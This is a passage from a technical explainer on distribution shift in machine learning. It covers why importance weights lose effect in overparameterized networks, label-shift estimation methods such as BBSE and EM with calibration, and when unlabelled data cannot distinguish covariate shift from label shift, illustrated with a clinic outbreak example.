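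| 1,000,000 | 20.1 | 14.5 | −0.16 | 58% |

Without the weight, the boundary is at 0 throughout. With it, the boundary returns towards 0, but extremely slowly.

The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, which is farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this boundary whenever a linear classifier can separate the classes. As the margins grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks like e^(−margin), so the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate. For almost all data sets, the distance to the maximum-margin boundary shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the number of gradient steps.

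Weights do not alter this limit as long as they are positive and bounded. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that a weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and copies of a point do not change which boundary is farthest from the data. A weight of zero can change the boundary because it deletes the example. Consistent with this, Byrd and Lipton found that when they removed part of one class from the training set, the networks assigned more test images to the larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

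The weights may have had little effect because a correctly specified model doesn't need them, since the correct label for a picture doesn't depend on how common cats are. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. A clear picture of a dog then has the label "cat" one time in twenty, so if cats have more than 19 times the weight of dogs, the classifier with the lowest weighted risk labels every clear picture "cat". The weights still had little effect, because the networks fitted the flipped labels too.

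### Regularization, early stopping and batch normalization

L2 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which stops the margins from growing without limit. In the two-point example, with a weight of 256 and a penalty of (μ/2)(a² + b²), the boundary settles at −0.50 for μ = 0.1, at −0.38 for μ = 0.01 and at −0.30 for μ = 0.001. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty coefficient of 0.001 restored part of the effect in their networks, but they asked why anyone should have to tune the regularization strength to get the right weighting.

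Early stopping has the same drawback, since the boundary in the table changes with the stopping time. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't penalize large parameters, did not restore the effect. Batch normalization, which rescales the values passed between layers, preserved some of it. A residual network (a deeper type of image network) still responded to the importance weights after 1,000 epochs with batch normalization, but not without it. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why, because the last layer's parameters still grew large.

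### Later theory

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear classifiers, bounded weights do not change the classifier that training converges to, but do affect how fast it converges. Convergence is faster when examples close to the decision boundary have larger weights. For neural networks, they proved that as the L2 penalty shrinks to zero, the margin, rescaled for the size of the parameters, tends to the same maximum for any bounded weights. This result is weaker because two networks with the same margin can still classify new images differently.

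Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the argument to weights that change during training, provided that they settle at positive values. This covers methods that keep raising the weight of whichever examples or groups have the highest loss. Their argument for linear regression does not depend on the logistic loss. Each gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one setting of the parameters reachable by such steps fits all the labels, so every weighting that drives the training error to zero ends there.

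Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Plain training, importance weighting and a method with changing weights all arrived at the same parameters. A small L2 penalty (0.1) made no difference. A large one (10) led to different solutions, but the training loss no longer reached zero. The researchers also proved that regularization has to lower training performance noticeably before the weights can matter much, assuming training without early stopping and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models.

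Wang and colleagues avoided the problem for classifiers by changing the loss. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, so weighting an example has the same effect as subtracting a constant from its margin. If the loss instead falls like 1/margin, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, which matters even when the margin is large. In the two-point example, the ratio of the two margins then tends to the cube root of 256, about 6.3, and the boundary stays near −0.73 however long training lasts.

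The cube root also appears in their theorem about a target with balanced classes, where the weight on the rare class should be about the cube of the imbalance, or roughly 1,000 for an imbalance of 10:1. With that weight, the test error can go to zero in a setting where the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above 1/8.

They tested the idea on the same cats and dogs, but with ten cats for every dog in training and equal numbers in the test set. The networks trained past 100% training accuracy, except in the last row of the table, where training stopped at the best weighted accuracy on validation data. The test accuracies are averages over ten runs:

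| Weighting | Cross-entropy (the usual loss) | Loss falling like 1/margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| 10:1 | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| About 32:1 | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| 10:1, early stopping | 62.5% | 63.4% |

The new loss makes the weights work, since accuracy rises with the weight in the right-hand column but not in the middle one. It is less impressive as a practical remedy. With the standard 10:1 weights it only matches unweighted cross-entropy, and early stopping with the usual loss is nearly as accurate as the new loss with stronger weights. When Wang and colleagues tuned both the loss and the weights, accuracy rose to 67.3%, but a competing method that adjusts the network's scores for each class reached 69.3% after equally careful tuning.

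### Recent tests, including fine-tuned models

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly accept that weights lose their effect at the end of long training, and they study where weights still help. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common classes by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other at step 183. With weights, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. In their simplified model of a network, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the training labels. Here that strength is about √10 times greater for the common classes than for the rare ones. Weights even out the learning speeds, but the network reaches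 the same final solution with or without them.

Fine-tuning often falls between the extremes of a small model with plenty of data and a network that can fit anything. A common way to correct a large pretrained model is to retrain only its last layer, which is a linear classifier, on a limited set of new examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights do work there, but that the usual ones are too small. Let π be the share of the rarer of two classes and δ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples. For normally distributed data and squared loss, the two classes have equal error when the weight on the rarer class is

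(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and very many examples, the best weight is the ordinary ratio of 4. It rises to 7 with δ = 0.2 and to 25 with δ = 0.35, and from δ = 0.4 no weight is large enough. The ordinary weight can still give most of the reduction in error. With δ = 0.2 and well-separated classes (centres four standard deviations apart), their equations give an error on the rarer class of 9.4% without weights, 5.7% with a weight of 4 and 5.5% with a weight of 7. Stromberg and colleagues also found that the best weight grew as the number of examples fell with a fine-tuned image network on photographs of faces.

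There is less evidence on importance weights in transformers, the networks behind language models. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports an experiment with models that learn a new task from examples in their input. Reweighting the pretraining tasks to make them more evenly spread gave a small improvement under large shifts when the tasks came from a heavy-tailed distribution, and almost none in another setting.

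Some recent fine-tuning methods use weights to keep the model close to its pretrained state. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gives more weight to examples on which the pretrained model already does well, and *PriFT* (2026) gives less weight to words or word fragments to which the pretrained model assigns low probability. These weights are not ratios of target to source probability, so they do not correct a shift in the data.

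### When to expect an effect

Importance weights can change the trained predictor if the model still makes errors when training ends and could reduce some of them by increasing others. This happens with small models, such as Shimodaira's straight line, and with larger models that cannot fit their data. Xu and colleagues proved that the weights influence the solution when a linear classifier cannot separate the classes. Label noise has this effect only if the model cannot memorize the noise, or if regularization or early stopping keeps it from doing so.

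Importance weights can affect a trained network without improving its predictions. Xu and colleagues warn that regularization strong enough to restore the weights' effect also changes the margins, which may make predictions worse. Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat ERM, even with early stopping.

Importance weights still work for estimating a fixed network's target risk, whatever the network's size, but the source examples must be held out from training. A network that fits its training set perfectly has zero error on every training example, so its weighted training error is also zero, whatever its error on the target distribution.

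## Label shift: a clinic where a disease becomes more common

After the nurse's phone calls the clinic could still rely on its old labels, but in the outbreak it cannot. Even so, it can work out what happened before it has a single new diagnosis. It knows that 41% of its patients now have fever, up from 27%, and that fever used to occur in 90% of the ill and 20% of the well. If those two rates still hold, and π is the share of patients who are now ill, then

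0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.41,

so 0.7π = 0.21 and π = 0.30.

Counting every patient with fever as ill would have given 41%. González and colleagues call this "classify and count". It would also have been wrong before the outbreak, giving 27% instead of 10%. The equation removes the false alarms and adds the missed cases.

Dividing by 0.7 magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the share with fever and 2.2 points for the estimate of π. With 100 patients, the standard error for the estimate of π is 7 points.

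### Correcting the probability for one patient

Suppose a model trained before the outbreak uses several symptoms to give a patient a 0.20 probability of being ill. The odds are 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. Ill patients are now 3 times as common as they were (0.30/0.10) and well patients 0.78 times as common (0.70/0.90), so the odds rise by a factor of 3/0.78, or 3.86. The new odds are 0.96, a probability of about 0.49. The symptoms are as strong evidence as before, and only the starting odds have changed. The same calculation raises the probability of illness for a patient known only to have fever from 1/3 to 0.66, the figure in the first table of shifts.

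For any number of classes, let w(y) = Q(y)/P(y) be the ratio of the new frequency of class y to the old one. Then

Q(y|x) = w(y) P(y|x) / Σ w(y′) P(y′|x),

where the sum runs over all classes y′. The correction needs no retraining. That is an advantage with large neural networks, on which training with importance weights may have little effect.

### Black box shift estimation

Fever served the clinic as a crude classifier. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, put an arbitrary classifier f in its place and called the method black box shift estimation (BBSE). It has four steps:

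1. Train f on half of the labelled source data.
2. On the other half, record how often each predicted class i occurs together with each true class j. These frequencies form the confusion matrix C.
3. Run f on the unlabelled target data and record the share μ of each predicted class.
4. Solve the linear system Cw = μ for the weights w.

At the clinic the system is

0.09 w(ill) + 0.18 w(well) = 0.41

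0.01 w(ill) + 0.72 w(well) = 0.59,

which gives w(ill) = 3 and w(well) = 0.78. The four coefficients are the inner cells of the training table divided by 1,000.

The method works because f's output depends only on the input. If P(X|Y) stays the same, f predicts each label for members of a given class as often as before, whether the prediction is right or wrong. So f can be inaccurate, as long as its errors can be measured on the source data. Its outputs don't have to be good probabilities either, since the method only counts them.

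The most accurate classifier can be the wrong choice for this estimate. Before the outbreak, predicting that everyone is well produced fewer errors than the fever rule, but those predictions don't change when the outbreak begins. C is then singular, and the system has no unique solution. Lipton and colleagues suggest averaging predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted classes. A model that outputs 1/3 for fever and 0.014 for no fever never predicts illness, but its average output rises from 0.10 to 0.145 in the outbreak. Its average is 0.301 on ill patients and 0.078 on well ones, so (0.145 − 0.078)/(0.301 − 0.078) again gives an illness rate of 0.30.

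A nearly singular matrix allows a solution but a poor one. Take a cough that 60% of the ill have and 50% of the well. In the outbreak 53% of patients cough, and the equation still gives 30%, but now the sampling error is divided by 0.10. With 1,000 patients the standard error of the estimate is 16 points. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for a large enough source sample, the squared error of the weights is at most

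(C₀/σ²) · (‖w‖² ln n / n + k ln m / m),

where C₀ is a constant, n and m are the numbers of source and target examples, k is the number of classes and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, a measure of its distance from being singular. For a perfect classifier σ is the frequency of the rarest class, here 0.10. The fever rule has σ = 0.085 and the cough rule 0.014, so the cough rule's bound is about 36 times larger. The term ‖w‖² grows with the shift. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise anyone who can choose the training examples, and does not know the future frequencies, to collect equally many from each class.

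### Conditions for the estimate

BBSE assumes that P(X|Y) is fixed, that every class in the target also occurs in the source, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The clinic can check the third assumption on its own data, but it may not notice if the first or second fails.

Take the new strain that gives fever to only 60% of the ill. If 41% of patients have fever, then 0.6π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.41 and more than half of them, 52.5%, are ill. A clinic that still used the old rate of 90% would report 30%. González and colleagues found in their experiments that many estimators that handle label shift well are not necessarily reliable under other shifts, and that none of those they tested handled every kind. (The same 41% could also come from a pure covariate shift.)

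Or suppose a second infection, absent from the training table, arrives and also gives fever to 90% of those who catch it. If 10% of patients have the old disease, 20% the new one and 70% neither, the share with fever is 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.41. The clinic would again report that 30% have the old disease, three times the true figure.

Adding the new infection to the training table would not be enough, because a yes-or-no input gives only a single number, 41%, which cannot determine how the patients divide among three classes. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the general condition that the weights are identifiable if the input distributions of the different classes are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A mild form of the disease that gave fever to 55% of its patients would violate this condition, because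 ten such patients would be expected to include as many with fever as a group of five ill and five well ones. A second symptom might tell them apart. Otherwise, the practical solution is to merge the classes that the classifier confuses, which loses their separate frequencies but keeps those of the other classes.

Some violations can be detected. A fever share of 15% would imply a prevalence of −7%. Sampling error can produce a negative estimate when the true prevalence is close to zero, but a large negative value suggests that the assumptions are wrong. BBSE sets negative weights to 0 before retraining because they would reward errors. Lipton and colleagues also propose reweighting the source examples with the estimated weights and testing whether the reweighted inputs resemble the target inputs. This test has no power when fever is the only input, because two weights can always match one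 share, but it can detect a mismatch in richer data.

### The experiments of 2018

Lipton and colleagues simulated label shift in standard image collections by resampling the classes. To test detection, they split the training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each. They removed a fraction of the fives from the training and validation sets and trained a small network for five epochs. They then used a statistical test to compare the network's outputs on the validation and test images. The test kept to its nominal false-alarm rate when there was no shift. With half of the fives removed, it detected the shift more often than a leading test that compared the images themselves. Training the network for longer made the test more sensitive.

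To test estimation, they drew random target frequencies for the ten digits, from nearly even to very uneven, and compared BBSE with kernel mean matching adapted to label shift. BBSE's error fell faster as the data grew. The kernel method was impractical beyond about 8,000 examples because its computing time rises with the cube of their number. On CIFAR-10 they could therefore compare the corrected classifier only with an uncorrected one, and the corrected classifier generally did better under large shifts. BBSE did worse than the baselines on very small data sets, where using half of the labelled examples to estimate the matrix leaves too few to train the classifier well.

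All of these label shifts were artificial, so P(X|Y) was fixed by construction. The results show how well the method estimates the weights when its main assumption is true, but give little evidence of how often it is true.

Epidemiologists had already used the confusion-matrix equation in 1966 to correct a screening test against a more reliable one, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge. Lipton and colleagues added the error bounds and applied the equation to modern classifiers and high-dimensional inputs.

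### The older route: expectation-maximization

In 2002 the confusion matrix was already the standard method against which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, compared a new one. Their procedure uses the classifier's probabilities and needs no confusion matrix. At the clinic it runs as follows:

1. Start from the old frequency of illness, 10%.
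2. Correct every new patient's probability with the formula for Q(y|x), using the current frequency.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all new patients. The average is the new frequency.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequency stops changing.

The estimates are 14.5%, 18.9%, 22.7% and 25.4% after the first four rounds and 29.8% after ten, approaching 30%. The procedure is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for maximizing a likelihood when some of the data, here the diagnoses, are missing. Each round makes the observed inputs more probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum, but a later proof showed that the log-likelihood is concave, so every local maximum is global.

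They tested it on artificial data with 20 measurements and two classes. A small network learned from 500 cases of each class, then met test sets of 1,000 cases in which the share of the first class ran from 10% to 90%. These are averages over ten repetitions:

| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
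| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Both methods estimated extreme shares as closer to 50% than they were. The confusion matrix probably corrected too little because Saerens and colleagues computed it on the training cases, where a network makes fewer errors than on new ones. BBSE avoids this problem by using held-out data. Even a rough estimate of the share recovered most of the possible gain in accuracy.

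### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that one in five patients given a probability of 0.20 is ill. Neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose the clinic's model gives patients with fever a probability of 0.60, when only a third of them were ill in the source. EM treats the 0.60 as correct and estimates a prevalence of 42% in the outbreak. Without an outbreak, it would estimate 25%, although the true prevalence is 10%. BBSE gives the right answer in both cases with the same model because it uses measurements of how the model behaves on each class.

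*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019), which also contains the proof of concavity, proposes changes to EM. One is to use the model's average output on held-out source data as the old frequency. At the clinic this average is 17.2%, and EM then correctly finds no shift when there is none. In the outbreak, EM estimates that illness has become 2 times as common, when the true factor is 3, so the model's probabilities also need correcting.

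The usual repair, temperature scaling, divides all of the network's raw scores by one constant, fitted on held-out data. This reduces overconfidence, but it can leave the network favouring some classes. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a constant for each class. Alexandari and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10, with 8,000 held-out source images and 8,000 target images. The table gives the median squared error of the weights, multiplied by 100,000, over 100 runs:

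| Method | Large shift | Small shift |
|---|---|---|
| EM, uncalibrated | 795 | 60 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 693 | 58 |
| EM, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 22 | 47 |
| BBSE, averaging probabilities | 92 | 47 |

Calibration matters most when the shift is large. In that case, uncalibrated EM had almost nine times the error of BBSE, while well-calibrated EM had about a quarter of BBSE's error. Another test used photographs of the retina, graded for damage from diabetes, and changed the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. With 1,000 held-out photographs, uncalibrated EM raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, and EM with bias-corrected calibration raised it by about 4.7. But on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a regularized form of BBSE was more accurate than EM when the shift was small and the sample large.

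Calibration matters for BBSE too when its weights are used to correct individual predictions. For a patient with fever, the correction would raise the clinic's overconfident model's prediction from 0.60 to 0.85, when the correct probability is 0.66. Alexandari and colleagues found that applying the formula to uncalibrated predictions sometimes lowered accuracy.

Garg and colleagues explained why EM can be more precise than BBSE. Both methods choose weights that make a summary of the source inputs match the same summary of the target inputs. In BBSE's basic form the summary is the predicted class, and in EM it is the full list of predicted probabilities. Suppose the clinic's thermometer separates high fever, which 80% of the ill and 2% of the well have, from slight fever, which 10% of the ill and 18% of the well have. The totals are still 90% and 20%, but most patients with slight fever are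 well. Using three levels (high, slight and no fever) instead of two cuts the standard error for 1,000 patients from 2.2 points to 1.7, about the same reduction as adding 600 patients. In their experiments, EM's squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE's, depending on the size of the shift. They also proved that, as the target sample grows, EM converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated and the confusion matrix of its probabilities is invertible. A classifier can be calibrated without matching the true P(Y|X). For example, the clinic's fever-only model with outputs 1/3 and 0.014 is calibrated, although a model that used more symptoms would be more informative.

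*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) still treats EM with bias-corrected calibration as the strongest existing method. The paper's own method first counts the predicted classes of the most confident predictions. It then takes the remaining examples in order of confidence, corrects each prediction using the class frequencies counted so far, and adds the predicted class to the count. Because it uses only the top class, it needs a weaker form of calibration, and they report that it consistently outperformed EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But it assumes an accurate classifier. At the clinic, the confident predictions are for patients without fever, who are all predicted to be well, so the estimated frequency of illness would start at zero and stay there.

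### Small samples

When examples are few, estimated weights are noisy, and retraining with them can do more harm than the shift itself. In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) add a penalty to the linear system that pulls the weights towards 1, which means no shift. This introduces a bias when the shift is real. They report better accuracy than earlier methods, especially with small samples and large shifts, and prove a bound on the target error that does not depend on the number of inputs. In the retina experiments, the benefit shrank as data accumulated. When Alexandari and colleagues raised the share of healthy eyes to 90%, the penalty cut the squared error of the weights from 0.32 to 0.05 with 500 held-out photographs, and from 0.05 to 0.02 with 1,500.

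Another response is to report the uncertainty in the estimated weights. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show that ignoring it can break guarantees that rely on those weights. They built prediction sets, lists of possible labels meant to include the true one 90% of the time. When they had 100 source and 100 target examples and treated the estimated weights as exact, the sets included the true label less than 90% of the time.

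Their method puts a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share, then keeps all weights consistent with some combination of values inside those intervals. For each class, two linear programs (optimization problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) find the smallest and largest of these weights. The resulting weight intervals are valid for any sample size and never wider than those of an earlier method that carried the confidence intervals through the solution of the system. The usual intervals for EM, by contrast, assume large samples.

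The clinic can do a simplified version by hand. If 41 of 100 new patients have a fever, the 95% interval for the fever share is 31% to 51%. The 100 ill patients in the training table put P(fever|ill) between 0.82 and 0.95, and the 900 well ones put P(fever|well) between 0.17 and 0.23. Combining the extremes of these three intervals gives a prevalence between 12% and 52%, with a confidence of at least 85%. Even if the clinic knew the new fever share exactly, the range would be 25% to 36%, because the two old rates would still be uncertain.

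### Labels on a continuous scale

Some labels are numbers, such as the time a transplanted organ lasts. The weight is then a function w(y), and the linear system becomes an integral equation,

Q(x)/P(x) = ∫ w(y) P(y|x) dy.

The integral averages w over all labels compatible with x, which smooths out the details of w. Recovering those details requires undoing the smoothing, which can turn small errors in the estimated left-hand side into large errors in w.

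Unlabelled target data can sometimes fit two different label shifts equally well. *Survival analysis under label shift* (Zong, Ma and Van Keilegom, 2025) gives an example with an input Z that is 1 or 2 and a survival time T. In the source, log T is normally distributed around 0 for both values of Z, with twice the spread when Z = 2. Z therefore gives information about how far a survival time is from the median, but not about whether it is above or below. If the typical survival time doubles in the target, the inputs have the same distribution as if it had halved, so the two cases can't be distinguished with any amount of unlabelled data.

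Even where the answer is unique, estimating the weights can take a lot of data. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, prove that their estimator's error shrinks like n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where n is the sample size and ι measures how smooth w is, and that no method can guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions. With ι = 1 the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. For very smooth weights the rate approaches n^(−1/2), and about 4 times as much is enough. If there are enough examples for estimating w, the regression that uses the estimated weights converges as fast as it would without a shift. Otherwise, the error in w dominates.

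Zong and colleagues apply their method to liver transplants, with privately insured patients as the source and patients on Medicaid or Medicare, the American public insurance programmes, as the target. They take the shorter survival in the target group as a sign of possible label shift. This is weak evidence, because covariate shift could also explain it if publicly insured patients were older or sicker to begin with and survival for any given patient were unchanged. Label shift would also require the inputs to have the same distribution in both groups among patients with equal survival, and those inputs include facts about patient and donor that were settled before the operation.

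## Covariate or label shift: when unlabelled data cannot decide

The estimate that 30% of the clinic's patients are ill assumes that 90% of the ill and 20% of the well still have fever. Suppose the clinic assumes covariate shift instead. Then a third of the patients with fever are still ill, and so are 10 in 730 of those without. With fever in 41% of patients, the prevalence is

0.41 × 1/3 + 0.59 × 10/730 = 0.145,

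or 14.5% instead of 30%. The probability of illness for a patient with fever is 0.33 instead of 0.66. The figure of 0.145 came up under label shift too, as the average output of the old model on the new patients, but there it was raw material for a correction. Under covariate shift it is the final answer.

Both accounts imply that 41% of patients have fever, which is all the clinic has observed, so it cannot tell which is right by taking more temperature readings of this kind. But the two accounts call for different rules. Under covariate shift, classifying every patient as well has an error rate of 14.5%, while classifying only those with fever as ill has an error rate of 28%. Under label shift, the rates are 30% and 17%. A clinic that picks the wrong account makes nearly twice as many errors as it needs to.

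### What the target inputs leave open

Unlabelled target data are compatible with any prevalence unless an assumption from outside the data constrains the target distribution. That distribution is the product Q(x)Q(y|x), and the unlabelled data determine only Q(x), so any choice of Q(y|x) fits them. The prevalence would be 41% if everyone with fever were ill and nobody else was, but it could also be 0% or 100%. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, therefore calls the problem "ill-posed".

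More detailed inputs help a little, because they can rule out label shift. Suppose the thermometer separates high fever (80% of the ill, 2% of the well) from slight fever (10% of the ill, 18% of the well). Under label shift, the share of patients with slight fever must lie between 10% and 18%, whatever the prevalence. An outbreak that raises the prevalence to 30% gives 25% high fever and 16% slight fever, or 41% in total. If a nurse on the phone had instead produced the same 41% by keeping callers without fever at home, 15% of patients would have high fever and 26% slight fever, which label shift cannot produce.

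No such test exists for covariate shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, points out that reweighting the source inputs, with P(Y|X) unchanged, can match any distribution of target inputs if source and target overlap. So covariate shift fits the thermometer readings perfectly even after a real outbreak.

The covariate shift estimate for the outbreak is 22% with three levels of fever, but it was 14.5% with two. The label shift estimate is 30% either way. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, explains the difference. If P(X|Y) is stable, it stays stable when we discard part of the input, but P(Y|X) may be stable for the full input and change for a reduced one, as it did when the ageing clinic recorded fever but not age. He proves that a stable P(Y|X) stays stable for a reduced input, whatever the target, only if the reduced input predicts the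 label as well as the full input does. The clinic therefore cannot use the gap between the two covariate shift estimates to reject covariate shift.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions guarantee success for a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Success means that, with large enough samples, the learner's target error comes close to that of the best rule in some fixed set. They examined three assumptions:

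- Covariate shift, as defined above.
- Similar inputs. Wherever two rules in the set disagree, that region has nearly the same probability in source and target.
- A shared good rule. Some rule in the set has a low error on both source and target.

They proved that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two is not enough, for any algorithm.

One of their examples resembles Ben-David's puzzle about the 100th decimal digit. Evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 belong alternately to the source, where every label is 0, and the target, where every label is 1. The rules are thresholds, which assign 1 below some t and 0 from t upwards. With six source points and six target points, the shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most 1/6, and closer spacing makes the difference as small as one likes. Covariate shift also holds, since no point occurs in both the source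 and the target.

A second target could have the same points, all labelled 0. The learner would receive the same data and so give the same answers. If it labels a share s of the target points 1, its error is 1 − s on the first target and s on the second, so it is at least 1/2 on one of them. Giving the missing points a tiny probability in the source would create formal overlap, but a sample of ordinary size would still not contain them.

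Under covariate shift, unlabelled target data can fail to identify the right rule even when a single rule does well on both source and target. Consider rules that predict 1 below a threshold t and 0 above it. Suppose every source input lies below 0.5 and has the label 1, and every target input lies between 0.5 and 1. If the target labels are all 1, the threshold t = 1 is perfect on both source and target. If they are all 0, t = 0.5 is perfect on both. The two thresholds fit the source data equally well, and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in either case.

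Transfer becomes possible when the inputs are similar and a shared good rule exists. Call the shared rule h and let λ be the sum of its source and target errors. A rule f trained on the source can go wrong in the target only where h does or where f and h disagree. The probability of disagreement in the target exceeds that in the source by at most some d, the measure of how dissimilar the inputs are. In the source, f and h can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up,

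R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d + λ.

If d and λ are small, plain training on the source is good enough, and this argument does not assume covariate shift. But λ depends on target labels. At the clinic, d is 0.14, the rise in the share of patients with fever, which can be measured from unlabelled data. However, λ is 0.245 under covariate shift and 0.36 under label shift. The bound is also loose. For "everyone is well" it is 0.485 under covariate shift and 0.60 under label shift, while the true errors are 0.145 and 0.30.

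Covariate shift is a stronger assumption at the clinic than these theorems suggest, because the clinic has only two possible inputs and has seen each of them hundreds of times. Ben-David and colleagues note this exception. With photographs or long patient records, hardly any input occurs twice, so the assumption gives a learner little information about inputs it has not seen. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But most of those examples can be unlabelled, so unlabelled target data provably help.

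The 2010 paper also describes pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where importance weighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. Shimodaira's regression problem can be turned into such a pair. Weighting cut the target error there because the labels followed the same curve in the source and the target. If the target labels had instead followed the line fitted without weights, with the same noise, weighting would have raised the error from 0.09 to 0.29. The source data and the unlabelled target inputs would be the same in both cases.

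### The argument from cause

Knowing how the data are generated can supply the constraint that unlabelled data lack. The usual rule, which Tasche (2022) credits to Storkey in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, is to use methods for covariate shift if the inputs cause the label and methods for label shift if the label causes the inputs. Tom Fawcett and Peter Flach had drawn this causal distinction in 2005, in a debate over whether a classifier's error rates within each class stay constant when class frequencies change.

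*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf and colleagues, 2012) generalises this reasoning. The process that turns a cause into its effect is usually separate from whatever determines how common the cause is. A virus raises the temperature of the people it infects in the same way whether it infects ten or a thousand. So P(effect|cause) tends to stay the same when P(cause) changes. There is no similar reason to expect P(cause|effect) to stay the same, because it depends on both P(effect|cause) and P(cause). The paper calls prediction from cause to effect causal learning and prediction from effect to cause anticausal learning. The clinic predicts illness from fever, which is anticausal, so on this argument it should expect P(fever|ill) to be stable and accept the 30%.

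The argument covers changes that act on the cause, but the nurse's phone screening acts on the effect and leaves P(ill|fever) stable. The clinic therefore needs to know what caused the shift as well as the causal direction, and it may have evidence of this beyond the fever share. Suppose it used to see 1,000 patients a month. An outbreak adds ill patients to the usual 900 well ones, so a prevalence of 30% means about 1,290 visits. If the nurse keeps people without fever at home, the usual 270 patients with fever still come, and a fever share of 41% means about 660 visits. The clinic can tell these two explanations apart from its appointment book, without any diagnoses, as long as nothing else has changed the number of visits.

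### Photographs graded by people

When people have labelled the images, the direction of cause is open to dispute. In the retina photographs graded for damage from diabetes, the disease damages the eye and the damage shows in the photograph, so the label seems to cause the input. But the label in the data set is a grade that a person assigned after looking at the photograph, so the input also causes the label.

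The difference shows up in borderline photographs. Suppose that graders call a kind of faint spot damage 40% of the time, and that the share of healthy eyes falls from 73% to 50%, as in one of the simulations by Alexandari and colleagues. The label shift formula multiplies the odds of damage by (0.50/0.27)/(0.50/0.73), or 2.7, which raises 40% to 64%. If "damage" means that the eye really is diseased, and 40% was the true rate of disease, the correction is right, because disease has become more common. If "damage" means the grade, and graders judge each photograph on its own, they will still call the same spots damage 40% of the time, and the correction makes the predictions worse. Graders who know that their clinic has many sick patients may become readier to see damage, and then P(Y|X) changes for the grades too.

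So the answer depends on which quantity the label stands for, and data sets rarely record that. The question matters little for photographs that leave no doubt about the label, because when the input determines the label, P(Y|X) stays fixed under label shift too. The simulation by Alexandari and colleagues can't settle the question either, because they changed the class shares by sampling photographs according to their recorded grade, which makes label shift true for the grades by construction.

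### Families that allow both changes

Instead of choosing, one can assume that both kinds of change occur. Factorizable joint shift, which He, Yang and Wang proposed in 2021, requires only that the ratio of target to source probability be a product,

Q(x,y)/P(x,y) = u(x) · v(y).

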